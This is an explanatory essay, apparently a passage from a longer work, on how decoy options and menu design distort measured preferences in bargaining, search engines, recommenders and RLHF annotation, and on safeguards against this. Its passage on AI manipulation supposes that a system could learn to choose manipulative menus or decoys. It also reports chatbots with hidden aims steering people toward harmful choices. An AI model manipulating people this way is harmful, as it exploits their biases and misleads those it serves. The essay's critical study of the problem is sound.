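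Adding a decoy did not always raise a contract's share. In the first experiment, 92 per cent of pairs agreed on 60–60 over 40–120, and no added contract raised that share. When the researchers cut the equal contract to 50–50 in the second experiment, 69 per cent of pairs agreed on it, and adding an extreme contract raised that share to 77 per cent. In some games, decoys for the more unequal contract had no effect. With 65–55 as the alternative, 18 per cent of pairs agreed on 40–120, and the share stayed at 18 per cent whether the added contract made 40–120 the middle option or was dominated by it.

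In another game, the researchers added a 50–50 contract as a decoy to the choice between 65–55 and 40–120, and 14 per cent of pairs agreed on it, although 65–55 would have given both people more. When the decoy was 55–45 instead, nobody agreed on it, and the target's share rose from 75 to 88 per cent. A designer who looked only at which contract paid more would have missed how much people liked an exactly equal split.

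Neither theory fits these results well. Fallback bargaining uses only rankings, so it can't explain why the effects depend on how equal the payoffs are. Nash's solution, with money as utility, picks 40–120 over 60–60 because the product of its payoffs is larger (4,800 versus 3,600), yet fewer than one pair in ten agreed on 40–120. Adding a dislike of inequality to people's utilities would help explain why so few did, but it wouldn't explain the decoy effects if the value of each contract still depended only on that contract.

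### Calculating which options to add

Galeotti and colleagues picked their decoys by hand. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, asked how a computer could pick them, given a choice model already fitted to each part of a population. The original menu is $C$, and the designer adds a set of options $Z$ from a larger pool. In the problem they call promotion, the aim is to make one option from the original menu the favourite, among the original options, of as many groups as possible. In the other two problems, the aim is to minimise or maximise disagreement between groups, which they define as

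$$D(Z)=\sum_{\{a,b\}}\sum_{x\in C}\bigl|p_a(x,C\cup Z)-p_b(x,C\cup Z)\bigr|.$$

Here $p_a(x,C\cup Z)$ is the probability that group $a$ chooses $x$ from the enlarged menu. The formula adds up the differences between every pair of groups for every original option.

Promotion is impossible in a logit model, because added options never change the odds between the original ones, but measured disagreement can still change. Suppose one group splits 80 to 20 between two options and another splits 20 to 80, so $D$ is 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2. If the designer adds an option that takes 90 per cent of the choices in both groups, the original options keep shares of 8 and 2 per cent in one group and 2 and 8 per cent in the other. $D$ falls to 0.12, although the groups disagree about the original two options as much as before. In one of Tomlinson and Benson's examples, city and suburban commuters choose between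 driving alone and public transport. Adding cycling and walking increases measured agreement the most, but only because the model predicts that fewer people in both groups will then choose either of the original options.

All three problems are NP-hard in models with context effects, so no known method solves every case quickly. Promotion is difficult because an option that helps the target may help one of its rivals even more. Suppose the target has a utility of 1, the first rival has 11 and the second has −11. The pool contains four options, which add 3, 5, 8 and 9 to the target's utility and twice as much to the second rival's. The target wins only if the amounts added to it total exactly 11, because the first rival is at least level with it at any lower total and the second rival is at any higher one. The designer therefore has to find the options that add 3 and 8. This is easy with four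 options, but the number of combinations doubles with each option added to the pool.

Promotion becomes simple if the original menu has only two options and added options affect every group in the same way, because the designer can add every option that helps the target more than its rival. Minimising or maximising disagreement remains hard even then.

For the harder cases, Tomlinson and Benson give an algorithm that looks for good approximate answers. When two sets of added options have nearly the same total effect on every group, it keeps only one of them. They tested it on models fitted to 5,029 commutes, 97,009 insurance purchases and 90,493 online shopping sessions. The insurance data covered 24 policies and two groups, homeowners and everyone else. For each pair of policies, they tried to make the less popular one the favourite by adding some of the other 22. This was possible for 252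 of the 276 pairs. A simple method that kept adding whichever policy helped most failed in 37 per cent of those 252 cases. Their algorithm succeeded in all of them unless it was set to search very coarsely, when it missed between 2 and 26.

These successes are predictions from the model with single-option effects in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, and no customer saw the redesigned menus. The model was fitted to choices from menus that were not randomly assigned to customers, so some of the apparent context effects may really be differences in taste. If so, some of the 252 redesigned menus would fail in practice.

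Tomlinson and Benson find the hardness results encouraging because the best possible manipulation is difficult to compute. But this offers limited protection, since a manipulator doesn't need the best possible menu, and their own algorithm found near-perfect ones for a realistic number of insurance policies. They also point out that using these methods requires already having data on people's choices and controlling the menus they see, as an online shop does.

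### Menus built by software

Search engines and recommender systems constantly choose what people see. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, collected 87 ways of steering choices from earlier research, including 23 that involve how the options are arranged. They note that almost all recommender systems steer people by showing only a subset of what is available, and that ordering the subset also steers them. No presentation is entirely neutral, because every list must have some order.

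Such a system can produce decoys by accident. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined records of 841 search sessions from three earlier studies and found 2,317 pairs of similar results in which one was much less relevant than the other. People were more likely to click on a result, and rated it as more useful, when the page also contained a poorer version of it. The apparent effect on clicks was stronger when the search task was easier, and people who knew less about the topic gave the better result higher ratings.

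These decoys were not randomly assigned, so results with decoys may have differed in other ways from results without them. Still, the findings fit an earlier experiment by Eickhoff, described by Chen and colleagues, in which paid assessors rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when they saw it beside a clearly worse one. Developers often use such ratings to build and test new search engines, so a decoy on one page could affect later rankings.

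A decoy may appear on a menu by accident or because a system has learned to use it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate four questions about manipulation: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it has something like an intent to do so, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. An incentive exists if influencing people would increase the system's reward in training. A shop's recommender that is rewarded for sales has an incentive to show decoys if they increase sales, but it may never learn to show them. Carroll and colleagues define intent as behaviour that looks like planning towards an outcome, and they make no claim about whether the system has a mind. A researcher could test for intent by changing the effect of decoys and seeing whether the system adapts. If it stopped showing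 decoys once they no longer increased sales, the earlier ones were probably not accidental.

Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems may benefit from making people's behaviour more predictable. Systems that measure preferences could have a similar incentive, because people's choices are easier to predict when 90 per cent of them pick the same option than when 60 per cent do. If developers rewarded a system for predicting answers and also let it choose the questions, it might learn to favour menus that exaggerate people's preferences, without anyone asking it to.

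There is little evidence that any AI system has learned to choose menus for this purpose. The stronger experiments on AI influence concern conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary financial or emotional problems with a chatbot. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful. In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful solution in 42 per cent of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, compared with 13 per cent after talking to a neutral one. This is evidence that chatbots can persuade people, but the four solutions stayed the same throughout, so the study did not test whether chatbots can design menus. A record of the menu alone would not show the chatbot's influence.

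Whether a decoy counts as manipulation depends partly on how it works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), contrasts manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information, with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons. A decoy can be a genuine offer, accurately described. If it works because the chooser takes a careless shortcut, it still fits their description of exploiting a bias. If the account by Howes and colleagues is right, the chooser is reasoning sensibly from a menu she takes to be a fair sample, and the problem is that the designer has let her believe something false about where the menu came from.

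### Training people to fit the formula

A designer can also change how people answer without changing the options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this openly, to make people's choices easier for a reward model to learn from. People watched pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and said which they preferred. They had already learned how the vehicle scored points, so the researchers knew the true reward for each route.

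To learn from these choices, a developer has to assume what people are comparing. They might compare the points the vehicle collects on each route, which the paper calls partial return, or how far each route falls short of the best available decisions, which it calls regret. These measures can rank outcomes differently. For example, winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but by regret, buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it won.

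The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other by displaying each route's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to calculate it, or changing the question. In the last experiment, they asked a control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to steer them towards partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to steer them towards regret.

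| Method | People per group | Fit to partial return | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Improved | Improved |
| Training | 10 | Improved | Improved |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Improved | No change |
| New question | 9 | Improved slightly | No significant change |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. In a further experiment, the grid had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to focus them on how much the vehicle's prospects had improved by the end of the route. The question did not significantly move people towards judging by that improvement, but it did move them towards regret. Changing a few words can alter what people's answers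 measure in ways the designer did not intend.

These experiments always offered two routes, so they didn't test what happens when an option is added. They show why a good fit between choices and a formula is weak evidence that the formula describes what people want. If a developer trained annotators to keep the odds of choosing one option over another the same on every menu, their choices would satisfy IIA because of the training. A closer fit also didn't guarantee a better result. After people learned to follow partial return, their choices fit that standard more closely, but a vehicle trained on those choices performed worse than one trained on the control group's.

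The researchers could check this only because they had taught everyone how to score points. They say their methods change how people express preferences without changing the underlying rewards, and that description is reasonable for the delivery game. But when annotators judge chatbot answers, there is no known score to compare their choices with. If a new question changes which answer they prefer, the developer can't easily tell whether it clarified their judgment or replaced it with the developer's own standard.

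Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several sets of answers, each under a different standard, because together they would contain more information than any one set. That seems safer than training people to use one standard and then treating their answers as what they wanted before the training.

### Recording and varying the menus

The simplest safeguard is to keep a full record of what each person saw. Without it, nobody can check later whether a large gap came from a favourable menu. The record should include the options and their order. When Rajput and colleagues moved an added paraphrase from the end of Jev's list to the start, the average shift in log-odds rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The record should also include any conversation before the choice and any earlier questions, because prices that people have already seen can affect later choices.

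Assigning menus at random lets researchers separate the effect of a menu from differences between the people who see it, but it doesn't make the average menu neutral. Suppose the pool of extra options contains three decoys for A and one for B, and each decoy shifts the log-odds by 0.9 towards its target. If every menu includes one decoy drawn at random from this pool, the log-odds shift by an average of 0.45 in A's favour. Researchers therefore need to inspect the pool as well as randomize the menus.

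Measuring the same pair of options on several menus shows how much the gap depends on the other options shown. A reasonable set of menus would include the plain pair, a decoy for each side and an extreme option at each end. The researcher can then report the range of gaps instead of a single figure. In the bargain over X and Y, a mediator who had seen only person 2's plain menu would report a gap of 0.8 and recommend X. A mediator who had also seen the decoy menu would report a range from 0.8 to 1.7. The recommendation changes at a gap between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on the convention, so the measurements don't determine which option to recommend. Both people should know that before they accept a formula's answer.

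How well this works depends on how many choices the researcher can collect. When people split about 70 to 30, and the researcher collects a hundred choices on each of two menus, the shift between them has a standard error of about 0.3, which is small enough to detect most shifts of 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 950 choices on each menu. An AI model can easily answer that many questions, but one person can't, and a shift of 0.2 could be enough to change the bargain. A researcher who repeats menus with one person can therefore detect a strong decoy but will usually miss a weak one.

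Another approach is to judge each option separately. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that a manager could get a preferred candidate hired by shortlisting a similar but slightly worse candidate, or a more extreme one who makes the favourite look moderate. They mention a common guideline that interviewers should compare each candidate with the job criteria instead of with the other candidates, which may reduce such effects, but they didn't test it. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label kept its answers stable but made them less accurate, so interviewers who never compare candidates might also make worse choices.

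Outsiders can inspect a system's menus without access to its workings. Chen and colleagues propose DEJA-VU, a measure for search engines based on both how many decoy pairs an engine returns and how relevant its results are. On 97 test topics, two recent ranking methods returned more relevant results than their rivals and were also less vulnerable to decoys, so reducing decoys doesn't have to make a search engine worse. The measure estimates how often decoys could affect people, but not whether anyone placed them deliberately. This may not matter much for measuring preferences, because an accidental decoy distorts the measured preference as much as a deliberate one.

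These checks help little if the same organisation builds the menus, keeps the records and profits from the result, as an online shop usually does. In a negotiation, the two sides could ask someone with no stake in the outcome to choose the menus, and agree on the pool of options before anyone answers. Letting each side add one option of its own may be less fair, because decoys in the bargaining experiments helped the 65–55 contract and did nothing for the 40–120 one. Two sides with the same right to add options could therefore have very different power to change the outcome.
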